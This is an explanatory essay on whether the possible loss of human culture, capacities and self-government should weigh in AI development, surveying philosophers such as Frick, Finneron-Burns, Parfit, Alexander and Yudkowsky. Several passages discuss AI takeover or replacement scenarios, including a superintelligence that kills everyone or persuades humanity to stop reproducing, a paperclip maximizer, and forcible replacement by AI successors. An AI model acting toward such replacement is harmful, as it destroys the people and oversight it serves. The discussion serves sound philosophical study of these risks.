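# Whether the possible loss of human culture and traits should shape AI development

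## Lives, species and valued features: the question and its terms

Most of the debate about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) concerns how many people might die, lose their work or fall under someone else's control. A smaller debate concerns the possible loss of human languages, music, moral arguments and ways of governing. Many people would count it a loss if these disappeared, even if nobody died. Philosophers disagree about whether anything of value would be lost if the people themselves were safe. If so, that could be a reason to build AI differently or more slowly, though slower development may well delay medical advances.

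### Two futures

Consider two possible futures with the same number of people. In the first, AI systems cure most diseases and run the economy and the government. Everyone alive today has a long and comfortable life, and so do their children. But people gradually stop doing what the machines do better. They no longer compose music or argue about justice, and parliaments stop meeting because they have nothing left to decide. After some generations there are eight billion healthy people and very little that anyone today would call a culture. In the second future, people keep composing, arguing and governing themselves. To do so they hold AI back, which slows medical progress, and more of them die early of diseases that people in the first future no longer get.

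If only lives count, the choice is easy. Suppose (the figures are invented) that people live to 90 on average in the first future and to 85 in the second. With eight billion people in each, the first contains 40 billion more years of life. The first future would still be better if the gap were five days instead of five years, because no other difference between the two would count.

Many people resist that answer, possibly for different reasons. Some suspect that life in the first future would be worse than it looks because people with nothing to decide would end up bored or humiliated. This worry is about individuals, and we can remove it by stipulating that the fading takes so long that no generation notices, and that everyone is as content as people in the second future. Some people will then drop their objection, but others will still think that something has gone badly wrong. They care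 about the *valued features of humanity*, meaning the capacities, practices and cultures that people prize in human life, as more than a means to contentment.

Two survey projects come close to measuring how common this attitude is, though neither asked respondents to make this choice. For *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed people in the United States and China, and about two thirds said that extinction within the next hundred years would be bad. The researchers also gave 185 Americans a list of possible reasons for this view. The loss of all human progress was among the three they endorsed most strongly, along with the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who would die. On average, respondents considered extinction bad whether or not it involved suffering. "Progress" is a vague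 word, though, and people who endorsed that reason may have been thinking of medicine rather than the arts.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) described three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. They asked whether the difference in badness was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Among British participants who had ranked the outcomes in the expected order, only 23% chose the second difference, the answer expected of someone who thinks extinction is uniquely bad. When the catastrophe left people unable to have children instead of killing them, the share rose to 47%. In an American sample, it rose from 19% to 29%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. More people therefore seem to notice that extinction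 ends something besides individual lives when nobody is killed, but they remain a minority, and the American evidence is weak.

The share was much higher, 77% in Britain, when participants read that survivors would have a wonderful future. They also read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so we cannot tell from their answers whether they minded losing the culture or the happiness. And humanity does not go extinct in the first of the two futures above, so these results are suggestive at best.

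### Four objects of concern

Someone who objects to the first future might worry about living individuals, the biological species, human capacities or particular cultures. Each of these can survive without some of the others.

*Living individuals* can suffer, and early death deprives them of years they would have enjoyed. The first future treats them very well.

The *biological species*, Homo sapiens, survives in the first future too. It could end without anyone dying early, if everyone freely chose not to have children. It could also end while much of what people care about continues. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2023) imagines a time when no human organisms remain, but billions of emulated minds, derived long ago from scans of human beings, run on computers. Each has a psychology and a virtual body much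 like ours. Mogensen expects many readers to find this very different in value from extinction as they usually picture it, and those who do were probably not thinking only of the species.

*Human capacities* are abilities such as speaking, loving, making art, reasoning about right and wrong, and governing oneself together with others. In the first future, a child could presumably still learn to compose if someone taught her, but nobody composes any more. It is not obvious whether an ability that nobody uses for three hundred years still counts as surviving.

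*Particular cultures* are narrower still. When the last speaker of a language dies, her grandchildren may speak another language just as fluently, so the capacity for language survives but that language is no longer spoken. Conversely, an archive could hold every poem in a language even if no one is left who tells jokes in it.

The word "humanity" covers all four, which causes confusion. Finneron-Burns (2024) observes in *‘Humanity’* that philosophers use the term in many ways, with no clear agreement on its meaning. The philosopher Émile Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, gives the example of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". An artificial superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person, would fit that definition, so if it killed every human being and carried on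 by itself, human extinction would not have occurred in Bostrom's sense. Two people can therefore agree that humanity must survive while one wants to protect Homo sapiens and the other would be content for AI to replace it (a position called successionism).

### Value with and without someone to benefit

Cultures do not have interests, at least not in the sense that individuals do. Latin, for example, cannot be hurt. So the end of a culture is bad only if it is bad for some people or if the culture had *final value*, the value a thing has for its own sake, apart from its usefulness to anyone. Torres gives the example of works of art. If humanity vanished, museums would slowly fall into disrepair and their paintings would rot, and on some views that would be bad in itself. Hospitals would fall into disrepair too, but with no patients left there would be little to regret. Mogensen notes that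 some philosophers think ecosystems, and perhaps species, can also matter without having interests.

Some people deny that an outcome can be bad if it is bad for nobody. On a *person-affecting view*, we should judge outcomes by how they affect people who exist or will exist anyway. The philosopher Jan Narveson applied this to extinction. He argued that nothing would be bad about everyone choosing to remain childless, and so people have no obligation to keep humanity going. On an *impersonal view*, an outcome can be better or worse without being better or worse for any particular person. The best-known example is the Total View, which ranks outcomes purely by the total value each contains. Adding a billion happy people would then improve the world, even though none of them would have missed anything by never existing.

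The disagreement over the two futures is mostly about what is valuable, and only partly about whether value needs a beneficiary. Person-affecting and impersonal views can each support either future. Someone who accepts the Total View and thinks that only wellbeing has value should pick the first, since it has as many people as the second and they live longer. An impersonal view supports the second only if it holds that something besides wellbeing, such as art or self-government, makes an outcome better. A person-affecting theorist might also choose the second, on the ground that having no say in one's own government makes a life worse for the person who leads it, however content that person feels.

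### Going extinct and being extinct

Torres gives the clearest account of views about extinction itself, distinguishing *going extinct*, which is a process, from *being extinct*, which is the state that follows. The two differ roughly as dying differs from being dead, and a person may dread only the first or dread both. Torres thinks nearly everyone accepts what the article calls the consensus view, that extinction would be bad at least insofar as it caused suffering or cut lives short. People disagree about whether anything else about extinction matters.

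On an *equivalence view*, human extinction is bad only because of the deaths and suffering involved in going extinct. Torres illustrates this with a superintelligence that persuades everyone, by good arguments and without coercion, to stop having children, so that the species dies out over the next 120 years. An equivalence theorist finds nothing bad in that. If the same machine killed everyone with drones or engineered germs, the theorist would call it the worst catastrophe possible, but only because it would have the most victims, and could describe everything wrong with it without using the word "extinction".

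On a *further-loss view*, the end of humanity is a loss in addition to any deaths and suffering that extinction involves. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick saw nothing obviously wrong with one person's celibacy, but he called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". A third camp, the pro-extinctionists, believes that being extinct would be better than continuing to exist. Most of them, including the philosopher David Benatar, firmly reject killing anyone to bring about extinction.

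The differences between these views show up on a graph with the number of deaths in a catastrophe on the horizontal axis and the badness of the catastrophe on the vertical axis. For equivalence theorists, further-loss theorists and most pro-extinctionists, the line rises as more people die. When the last person dies, the line goes flat for equivalence theorists, jumps for further-loss theorists and drops for pro-extinctionists.

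How much worse extinction is than the death of almost everyone depends on what one thinks would be lost. Derek Parfit, whose work shaped much of this field, held that the difference between 99% and 100% of people dying is far greater than the difference between peace and 99% dying, because only the last step destroys the whole future. Many who agree with him are thinking of the happiness of the enormous number of people who might have lived. Torres also lists other kinds of loss, including unfinished science, the disappearance of the only known moral agents, and the end of ordinary human activities. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has the last of these in mind when he mourns a world with "no more beautiful singing or graceful dancing or intimate friendship".

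Torres mapped views about extinction, which does not occur in the first future, but the same reasoning applies there. Someone who thinks the further loss consists only of missing happy people would have no objection to a world full of happy people who do not sing, while someone who shares Scheffler's regret would object, because the singing has stopped there too. The equivalence view also has a counterpart, on which the fading of a culture is bad only insofar as it harms people. Torres defends an equivalence view of extinction "with some qualifications" but admits to some sympathy with further-loss views, so the positions are less exclusive in practice than they appear on the map.

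### Whether the concern is legitimate, and how much it weighs

People often confuse two questions. The first is whether concern for the valued features of humanity is *legitimate*, meaning that their loss is a real reason against an outcome and the concern is not just nostalgia, bias or a disguised worry about individuals. The second is whether the concern is *weighty* enough to direct AI development when that may mean losing lives that faster progress would have saved.

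Answering yes to the first question does not commit someone to answering yes to the second. Someone can think that the death of a language is a real loss and still refuse to delay a cancer drug by a week to prevent it, because they value the patients more. Someone who denies that self-government has any final value may still want people to keep it, because a population that has handed every decision to machines has no remedy if the machines start treating it badly. That person could support much the same policy as someone who thinks self-government does have final value.

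Surveys by Coleman and colleagues show how far apart the two judgments can be. When asked about extinction on its own, 63% of one American sample agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. When a different American sample ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The low perceived odds of extinction may not explain this ranking. The typical American respondent put the chance of extinction this century at 5% and said it would have to reach 30% to deserve first place, but when the researchers got people to lower that threshold, their priorities did not change. It seems that people can sincerely regard something as terrible and still rank more familiar problems above it. The loss of culture alone, with everyone still alive, would presumably rank lower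 still, though the researchers did not ask about it. These findings don't establish what people *ought* to think, since a bias can be widespread.

Both questions now bear on decisions that AI companies are making. In November 2026, thezvi's newsletter *AI #196* reported that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. It also described a growing argument over "handoverism", which concerns whether people can build very powerful AI without ceding power to it. In December, the Hungarian business daily Világgazdaság reported in *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic had published proposals to slow work on the most advanced models for safety reasons, and that Anthropic had delayed training its next generation by at least six weeks.

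## What would have to survive for humanity to survive

The Cambridge English Dictionary defines humanity as all living human beings. On that definition, humanity ends when the last member of Homo sapiens dies. In *‘Humanity’*, the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns starts from this definition and looks for counterexamples by describing futures in which people are still alive and asking whether humanity has survived.

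### People without humanity

In *Last Man Standing*, a catastrophe leaves so few people, perhaps one man and one woman, that they can just about feed themselves and have children but can never rebuild the population. The species is not extinct, and someone who ranks outcomes by total wellbeing would prefer this to extinction, provided the survivors' lives are worth living. Finneron-Burns suspects that most people would ask what the point is, and she doubts that news of a few happy survivors would satisfy anyone who works on preventing extinction. The survivors are too few to do more than stay alive. She compares humanity to a forest, which lasts only if new trees replace the old ones. It is unclear how many people would be enough, just as nobody can say exactly how many trees a forest needs.

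In the *Stupid Virus* thought experiment, an infection takes away everyone's ability to reason. People are still Homo sapiens, but they can no longer use complex language, make art or discover anything. An anonymous reviewer suggested a version with no virus, in which people lose their intelligence by depending too heavily on technology. Derek Parfit described a group who think that the sciences, the arts and progress towards justice matter most, and Finneron-Burns argues that this group should find the Stupid Virus no better than extinction.

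The reviewer's version resembles the first of the two futures above, except that people there have only stopped using their abilities. Humanity survives in that future if it consists of abilities, at least until they decay from disuse, but it has already ended if it consists of what people do with their abilities.

In *Hell on Earth*, everyone leads a wretched life, perhaps because of a climate catastrophe or a totalitarian world government. People can still reason and remember, and some may write poems, but nobody flourishes. This is the least convincing of the three cases. Suppose the government falls after two hundred years and life improves. It would be more natural to say that humanity had survived a terrible period than that it had gone extinct and come back.

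In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), the philosopher Johann Frick argues that humanity has final value. Finneron-Burns quotes him as saying that this gives us reason to ensure that it "survives in a flourishing state", and asks whether flourishing is part of what humanity *is* or only part of what makes it valuable. If it is only the second, humanity survives in Hell on Earth but has lost its value. Either way, she thinks Frick should accept that extinction would not be bad for a world like that.

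She also discusses a case of Frick's own, in which human beings continue to exist, but in separate generations that each start from scratch, unaware that the previous one ever existed. Frick says that the species survives here but "a lot of what we mean by ‘humanity’ is lost". The people in this future need not lack any ability. They can reason, fall in love and make up songs, but they can't learn a song from a grandmother or finish a proof that an earlier generation began. A science that started over every seventy years would presumably make little progress. Finneron-Burns thinks that what is lost includes people's knowledge of, and connection to, those who came before and those who will come after.

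### Rival definitions

If humanity means the members of a species, it survives in all four cases. In Nautilus' *The Collapse Is Coming. Will Humanity Adapt?*, the biologist Daniel Brooks similarly distinguishes the species from "technological humanity", the part of human life that depends on technology. He expects Homo sapiens to survive in some form unless we blow up the planet with nuclear weapons, but he worries about technological humanity.

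If humanity is defined as a biological lineage, meaning us and our descendants, it can survive evolving into another species. Finneron-Burns presumes that most scholars of existential risk would likewise not think humanity had gone extinct if Homo sapiens slowly became another species of the genus Homo. Lineage also matters to some opponents of AI succession. *Alignment and succession*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends the right of "you and your lineage" to go on living and holding power even if someone proved that something else was "more optimal". But the people in all four cases have human parents, so this definition explains what has gone wrong no better than the first.

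A third option is to define humanity by its capacities and achievements. This easily explains the Stupid Virus. It also explains Last Man Standing, because two people struggling to eat will add little to science or music. Frick's generations are harder to explain, since they keep their abilities and lose only the chance to build on earlier work. Frick can account for this loss, because his list of humanity's special capacities includes "its sense of history" alongside language, reason, moral sensitivity and art.

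Someone else might define humanity as a connected history, in which each generation inherits something from the last and passes it on. Frick's generations fail to meet this definition by design, and the victims of the virus fail because they can no longer understand what they inherit. It is hard to say how much connection is enough. *Eigenism* (2026), which treats survival as the continuation of a "shared pattern", urges people to archive their cultures, private writings and relationships so that future minds can read them. But an AI could read everything people have ever written without taking up any of it, just as a scholar can read Sumerian tablets without being a Sumerian.

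*A Structural Framework for Succession* (2026) discusses the same gap for AI systems that developers copy or retrain. Even when a later system keeps the earlier one's records and internal circuits, that does not settle whether it counts as the same system, so someone has to decide whether to treat it as the successor. A company could make that decision about its own model, but nobody has the authority to make it for humanity, and the successors would not be neutral judges.

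### Humanity with no people in it

If humanity is a set of capacities, it could continue after the last human being died. Finneron-Burns imagines everyone uploading their mind to a computer and remaining conscious, much like the emulated minds Mogensen describes. An AI might also become conscious without having been a person. Either kind of being could make discoveries, have a culture and feel emotions, and disease would not shorten its life, so someone who values only these things would have no reason to regret the end of human beings.

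Toby Ord, who writes about existential risk, says his term "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents we create. Derek Shiller goes further and argues that we should engineer our own extinction to free up resources for AIs, because they would live much better lives than we do. Finneron-Burns suspects that writers like Ord and Bostrom are really concerned only about what human beings have or could do, not about human beings themselves.

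She ends up defining humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. On this definition, humanity has gone extinct in all three of her cases, and also if uploads or AIs replace people, even if the machines can do everything people did. To explain why bodies should matter, she borrows a distinction from the philosopher Bernard Williams. It makes no difference from the point of view of the cosmos whether humans or robots have these capacities, but it may matter *to us*, because we feel kinship with our own kind (whether that kinship is a bias is a separate dispute).

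The table shows whether humanity survives on each definition. The last row is Finneron-Burns's, and her definition does not clearly settle Frick's case.

| Humanity is… | Last Man Standing | Stupid Virus | Hell on Earth | Frick's generations | AIs with human capacities, no people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| members of the species | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| a biological lineage | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
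| capacities and achievements | Hardly | No | Yes, unless flourishing is required | Partly | Yes |
| a connected history | For a while | No | Yes | No | Only if they carry it on |
| human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing | No | No | No | Unclear | No |

Finneron-Burns chose her definition partly because it reflects what many people value about humanity, so the definition cannot show that they are right to value it. Someone with no attachment to human bodies would define the word differently. She also concludes that it is no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humans to go extinct, which is hard to accept. A world of uploads who remember their childhoods and still write to their friends seems much better than a lifeless one, even to someone who would much rather have kept the people. The loss seems to come in degrees, which her yes-or-no definition does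 not capture.

For many disasters, the choice of definition makes no practical difference. Mogensen notes that the sooner humanity ended, the more likely its end would coincide with the end of Homo sapiens. A pandemic that killed everyone next year would end the species, the lineage, the capacities and the history at once. Advanced AI is different because it could preserve some of these and end the others.

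### What an AI successor would have to keep

Some people outside philosophy also support handing the future to AI. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium about creating an AI that would be a "Worthy Successor". In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander asks what such an AI would need to be like.

In the optimistic story, AIs resemble people but are smarter. They live alongside humans for a while and then settle the galaxy, where they argue about politics, make art we could not understand and remember us fondly. The remaining humans stay on Earth or die out. In the pessimistic story, a paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. It is not conscious, and it destroys all records of human history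 for their atoms. Alexander expects something in between, and how bad he would consider it depends on which features it shares with each story.

The first is consciousness. Alexander thinks it would be a loss, "maybe a total loss", if consciousness vanished from the universe. Anything intelligent enough to outcompete us may be at least as conscious as we are. But it is also possible that only a few ways of processing information produce consciousness, and the successful AIs may not use any of them. This is a problem for anyone who defines humanity by its capacities, because an unconscious machine might prove theorems and write symphonies as well as a conscious one.

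Alexander would also more readily accept successors who were clearly separate individuals. Millions of copies of a model like GPT can run at once, but he is not sure whether a large group of them would be more like a nation or a hive mind. He gives no detailed argument for why individuality matters. One reason might be that several valued features of humanity, such as love and self-government, need more than one person.

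He also wants successors to care about art, science and philosophy. Some science would survive under almost any goal, since even a paperclip maximizer has to learn physics. Music is less secure because it may be an accident of how the human brain is built. Other arts may come from people's wish to impress one another, which an AI with a different sense of individuality might not share. Developers who optimized an AI ruthlessly for one goal could remove all of this without meaning to.

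None of these conditions requires human bodies. If an AI civilization met all of them, Finneron-Burns would still call the result extinction, but Alexander would think much of what he cares about had survived.

### Keeping happiness and losing the rest

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubt that a superintelligence would meet even the first condition. In *Losing the Future*, they argue that a feature of human minds will exist in the distant future mainly if something powerful wants it to. Consciousness might also last if it were the most efficient way to think, but their best guess is that it is not. Deep Blue, for example, played chess well without taking any pleasure in winning. They also know of no reason why gradient descent, which trains AI models through many small adjustments, would tend to produce minds that want consciousness to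 exist. If forced to make up a number, they would put the chance that a superintelligence ends up caring about consciousness at significantly less than 50%, and the chance that it cares about *happy* consciousness lower than that. This is a guess, though it is hard to see how anyone could currently do better.

Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a better outcome, in which the AI does value happiness. It might fill the galaxies with copies of the smallest possible brain that can feel pleasure, each feeling as much of it as possible forever. They think this would probably be a tragedy compared with the future we could have had, because it would contain no full lives and no variety, though someone who counts only total wellbeing should be delighted. They want there to be people who care about one another and do more than repeat the same pleasure. They are not defending the species itself, and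 don't much care whether our descendants have two eyes or five. This scenario is the reverse of Hell on Earth, where people keep their abilities but lose their happiness.

Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) makes a more general version of the argument. It imagines minds that inherit almost all human values but lack one. A mind without boredom might replay its single best experience forever. Another might enjoy the feelings of making a discovery and helping a friend without caring whether it had discovered anything or had a friend. A third might make real discoveries but place no value on experience, so that nobody would be there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky is not sure such a mind is possible. He thinks some values work more like numbers multiplied together than numbers added up, so losing one could reduce the total to zero instead of leaving most of it.

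One might object that this is provincial, and that alien minds could find their own goals worthwhile. Yudkowsky replies that he would welcome a galaxy full of strange beings whose lives he could never understand. But wanting a varied and surprising universe is itself a human value, which a paperclip maximizer does not share. He therefore thinks such a universe will come about only if someone who wants it has some control over the future.

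The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replies that this argument may also apply to many humans. Some of his friends would be content with a future of endlessly repeated bliss, or one in which people have wonderful experiences inside a machine. By Yudkowsky's standard, these friends would ruin the future if they controlled it. Carlsmith traces the problem to the assumption of extreme optimization. Two sets of values can agree about ordinary cases but lead to very different outcomes when someone pursues each as far as possible. He quotes Alexander, who compares them to train lines that share a track through the city and then end in opposite suburbs. For example, utilitarians and religious believers both approve of giving to charity, but their ideal universes are completely different.

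Carlsmith still thinks that plenty of humans with that much power would create a far better future than one full of paperclips. If he is right, small differences in values do not always destroy everything, and he suggests that this could be a clue about AIs too. His criticism weakens the prediction that AI successors will keep only a worthless fragment of human values, because that prediction depends heavily on something optimizing the whole future very hard. The criticism matters less for the claim that happiness alone would not be enough, since that claim needs no forecast about AI, though Carlsmith's friends would presumably reject it.

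### Transformation and replacement

Even if AIs were conscious individuals who loved philosophy, Alexander says, it would still bother him if they replaced humans by force. He imagines that scientists detect an alien fleet coming to kill all humans and take Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than us and presumably have hopes and dreams of their own. Alexander bets that if we found a way to defeat them, even the Google co-founder Larry Page, who reportedly criticized Elon Musk for preferring humans to digital life, would side with the humans. In Alexander's view, we have rights to life, liberty and property, however sophisticated the invaders are. He would be most willing to accept replacement by AIs that did not want to replace us by force.

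An equivalence theorist could agree with all of this, because the objection is to the killing and would apply no matter who inherited the Earth. It leaves open whether anything would be lost in a peaceful replacement. But the use of force is also evidence about the successors. Alexander says that aliens who want to kill humanity are not as superior as they think, and an AI that exterminated us would be a poor candidate for carrying on human moral reasoning.

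Gradual change seems much less threatening, though it isn't guaranteed to be good. Bostrom, whom Finneron-Burns quotes, thinks that modifying ourselves until we no longer counted as Homo sapiens "might well be very desirable". But in the reviewer's version of the Stupid Virus, people could lose their intelligence over several centuries without anyone being hurt.

Mogensen describes two ways to judge whether our distant descendants should count as human. Someone who wants to conserve valuable things that already exist will probably look at how similar the descendants are to us in mind and body, and will exclude those who have become radically alien. Someone who cares more about the quality of the values that govern the future can ask whether the changes that made the descendants different are "ratifiable", meaning roughly that they happened for the right reasons.

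Suppose one society gives up eating meat after a century of argument, and another stops caring about animals because its entertainment has made the subject seem dull. Both changes are slow and peaceful, but only the first looks ratifiable. On this second approach, very strange descendants could still count as human, while people much like us might not if their values had changed for bad reasons.

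Both tests are easiest to apply if people slowly turn into their successors, for instance by merging with AI. Alexander thinks this will not happen by default. People have never merged with their swords, cars or laptops, even though surgeons could implant a sword in someone's arm. A brain implant that does sums is not much better than a handheld calculator, and a true merger would rewire so much of the brain that it would be unclear whether the same person remained. Merging might also help only briefly. For about ten years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, teams of grandmasters and chess programs could beat the programs alone, but now the human adds nothing. Alexander expects any similar period for AI in general to end before merging becomes possible. If he is right, AI successors would be separate beings that people had built, and the second test would have to consider the values their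 makers gave them and how they came to power.

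## Whether humanity has value beyond the lives in it

People who agree about what would count as humanity surviving can still disagree about why it should survive. Mogensen contrasts two common explanations of what would be lost in extinction. One is that extinction would prevent an enormous number of good lives. The other is that humanity is already valuable, and we should conserve it like other valuable things. On the first, art and self-government matter only if they make lives go better, while the second might give them a value of their own. Frick rejects the first and defends the second.

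### The case for more lives

Frick calls the first explanation the Argument from Additional Lives. Jonathan Glover, Gregory Kavka and Derek Parfit published early versions of it in the 1970s and 1980s. It goes roughly like this:

1. All else equal, an additional happy life makes the world better.
2. The longer humanity survives, the more happy lives there will be.
3. So, all else equal, the world is better if humanity survives longer.
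4. We have a moral reason to make the world better.
5. So, all else equal, we have a moral reason to help humanity survive.

A "happy" life here is one worth living for the person who has it. The phrase "all else equal" allows for side effects. If people go on farming animals for another million years, for example, the extra suffering could make the world worse overall.

The first premise is the controversial one. Kavka supported it by comparing a universe with one planet of happy people to a universe with two. The universe with two seems better, even though the people on the first planet gain nothing from the second. If an extra planet of happy people improves the universe, an extra thousand years of happy people presumably does too.

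According to the argument, it doesn't matter when people live. Suppose humanity could consist of either 10 billion people for a thousand years or 10 million people for a million years (the figures are invented). Both futures contain 10 trillion years of life, so if the lives are equally long and happy, the argument gives no reason to prefer the longer history. Finneron-Burns describes an extreme case in *‘Humanity’*, in which many trillions of people all live at once and then humanity goes extinct. Anyone who thinks this would be worse than spreading the same lives over a longer period must value something besides the lives.

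### Making people happy and making happy people

Frick's main objection to the first premise is the *Intuition of Neutrality*, the thought that, within some range of wellbeing, adding a person to the world makes it neither better nor worse. When a couple decides not to have a child who would have been happy, few people think the couple has made the world worse. But most people think it would be wrong to have a child who was certain to live in agony. Philosophers call this pair of judgments the Procreation Asymmetry.

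Frick explains it by comparing wellbeing with promises. If you have promised to help a friend move house, you have a reason to help. But you have no reason to make promises just so that more promises are kept, and you do have a reason not to make a promise you know you will break. In the same way, if a person exists, we have reason to care how well her life goes. But the happiness a possible person would have is not a reason to create her, though we should not create someone whose life is bound to be miserable.

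The neutral theorist can still care about the quality of future lives. Suppose a couple could have a child now whose wellbeing would be 3, or wait and have a different child whose wellbeing would be 5. Frick says the second outcome is better, although it is better for neither child. His reason is that if someone is going to exist, their wellbeing matters, whoever they turn out to be. By the same reasoning, if there are going to be people in 2300, we should want them to live well.

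The philosopher John Broome has argued against the intuition that adding a person to the world is neither good nor bad. He says it cannot mean that adding a person is exactly as good as not adding one. If it did, adding someone at wellbeing level 3 and adding someone at level 5 would each be exactly as good as adding nobody. A life at level 3 would then be exactly as good as a life at level 5, even though the person at level 5 is better off.

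The intuition could instead mean that the two outcomes are neither better nor worse than each other, nor exactly equal. Broome replies that neutrality then becomes "greedy". A simple example with invented numbers shows the problem. In the first world, Ann exists alone with a wellbeing of 5. In the second, Ann still has 5 and Ben exists with 1. In the third, Ann and Ben have 4 each. The third world is better than the second, because the same two people have more wellbeing in total and share it equally. If adding Ben is neutral, the second world is not worse than the first. The third world is better than the second, so it is not worse than the first either. Yet Ann is worse off in the third world than in the first, and adding Ben was supposed to make no difference, so his neutral existence seems to have stopped her loss from making the world worse.

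Broome concludes that we should give up the intuition, but he does not endorse the Argument from Additional Lives. In his view, the absence of all those future people must matter a great deal "one way or the other". He leans towards thinking it would be bad, but says philosophers have more work to do before they can be sure.

Frick accepts that neutrality is greedy but denies that this is a problem. He thinks outcomes with different numbers of people are often "on a par", the philosopher Ruth Chang's term for things that are comparable even though neither is better and they are not exactly equal. If so, there is no reason to insist that adding someone can never offset a loss to somebody else. Frick also claims only that adding happy people is neutral in many situations and over a wide range of wellbeing, so some larger populations might still be better than smaller ones.

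This seems enough to cast doubt on the first premise. But parity also leaves Frick with little to say about many choices, including some in which present people make sacrifices for a larger future. Refuting one argument for humanity's survival also doesn't provide a better one.

### Humanity as something to sustain

Frick's argument starts from the claim that humanity has final value, as do natural wonders, great works of art and cultures. He bases this claim on humanity's special capacities, including language, moral sensitivity, art, science and a sense of history.

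Frick then asks how we should respond to something with final value. He cites T. M. Scanlon, who thinks that valuing something often doesn't mean trying to produce as much of it as possible, though people commonly assume it does. For example, someone who betrayed a friend to make several new ones would not be showing how much he valued friendship. Frick argues that the right response to a valuable thing that can last is usually to cherish and protect it, which includes wanting it to survive.

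Wanting humanity to survive does not require wanting more people alive at any one time. In the example above, Frick can prefer 10 million people for a million years to 10 billion for a thousand because humanity lasts longer, even though the total amount of life is the same.

The argument depends on humanity being the sort of thing whose value gives us reason to ensure its survival. Frick restricts the principle to things that can last if people take care of them, such as persons, objects, species and languages. He credits the philosopher Christine Korsgaard with pointing out that a concert is different. We should savour a concert while it lasts, but we can let it end without failing to appreciate it. Humanity looks more like a language than a concert, since it has no natural finishing point. Still, someone who thinks of human history as a story could say that we can value it fully and let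 it come to a good ending, and Frick would need a further argument to show that this is a mistake.

Frick says that humanity's value gives us no reason to ensure that it "grimly soldiers on". If our descendants' lives would not be worth living, he thinks the reason to keep humanity going would presumably be outweighed or cancelled. An outweighed reason would still count in favour of survival, though the suffering would matter more, while a cancelled reason would not count at all.

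He also does not say how strong this reason is or exactly what it is a reason to do. So even if the argument succeeds, it does not establish that anyone should delay a medical advance for humanity's sake.

### The ideal goods

In a short passage near the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) suggests a different answer. He says that two very different groups would share his view that extinction is much worse than the death of almost everyone. Both would point out that the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and that civilization is only a few thousand years old. If this possible history were a day, civilization so far would have taken up a fraction of a second.

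The first group, classical utilitarians, would mourn the lost happiness. The second group thinks the sum of happiness has little value and cares instead about what Sidgwick called the "ideal goods": the sciences, the arts and moral progress towards a wholly just world. They think extinction would be extremely bad because the highest achievements would have come in future centuries. Parfit expected the greatest progress in non-religious ethics, which he said many people had studied systematically only since about 1960.

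Parfit attributes this view to an imagined group and does not argue for it in the passage. But there is some appeal in the idea that an achievement can make the world better without making anyone's life go especially well. Frick mentions van Gogh and Kafka, whose lives may not have been particularly happy. A perfectionist, someone who values excellence for its own sake, can say that the world is better because they existed. Frick notes this as a possible exception to the Intuition of Neutrality.

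The philosopher Jonathan Knutzen (2023) argues in *Unfinished Business* that extinction would be unfortunate because it would leave important business unfinished. He thinks further cultural developments could make human history more "collectively meaningful", much as what a person does can make her life more meaningful. This collective meaning is not the sum of the meaning in individual lives. The argument gives no reason to continue a completed project, so if science were finished one day, it would no longer be a reason to avoid extinction.

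In *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, Michal Masny (2025) accepts the comparison with individual lives for the sake of argument, but says it gives us substantially different reasons to prevent extinction from the ones Knutzen discusses. A biologist who dies with her best experiment half done has lost something, but few people would say her life meant much less as a result. If the comparison holds, perhaps a civilization that ended in the middle of a great project could have had a meaningful history too.

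Someone who values the ideal goods would object to the first of the two futures described at the start, in which healthy people no longer compose or argue about justice, unless others carried on the work. But they might welcome AIs that wrote better music and proved deeper theorems than people could, since what matters is the quality of the achievement. The view also gives little reason to protect ordinary culture. A family might miss a lullaby it has sung for two hundred years more than anything else, even though the lullaby is probably not among the highest achievements of the arts.

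### Why humanity is like a forest

In *'Humanity'*, Finneron-Burns asks what Frick wants us to cherish. We can value the Great Sphinx of Giza and want it to last without wanting anyone to build more Sphinxes, but people die, so humanity can last only if new people are born. If Frick means that we should cherish individual humans without wanting more of them, we could do this while the last generation grew old and left no children. That would end in extinction, which he does not intend.

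If he means humanity as a whole, it is not clear what wanting "more instances" of it would involve. Groups of people on different planets would still belong to one humanity. Humanity lasts only if new people replace those who die, which is why she compares it to a forest.

Frick can accept the comparison without giving up much. A forester who replaces dead trees is not trying to have as many trees as possible and may even thin them out. Likewise, we could have reason to create enough people to continue humanity without having reason to create as many as we can. That reason would come from the whole they will belong to rather than from the happiness they will have, so it is compatible with the analogy with promises.

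Sustaining humanity is more demanding than sustaining a monument, because somebody has to have children. On Frick's argument, no particular person has a duty to do this, and people usually have enough children for their own reasons. If they stopped, the argument would imply a reason to have children for the sake of humanity, which many people would find an odd motive for becoming a parent.

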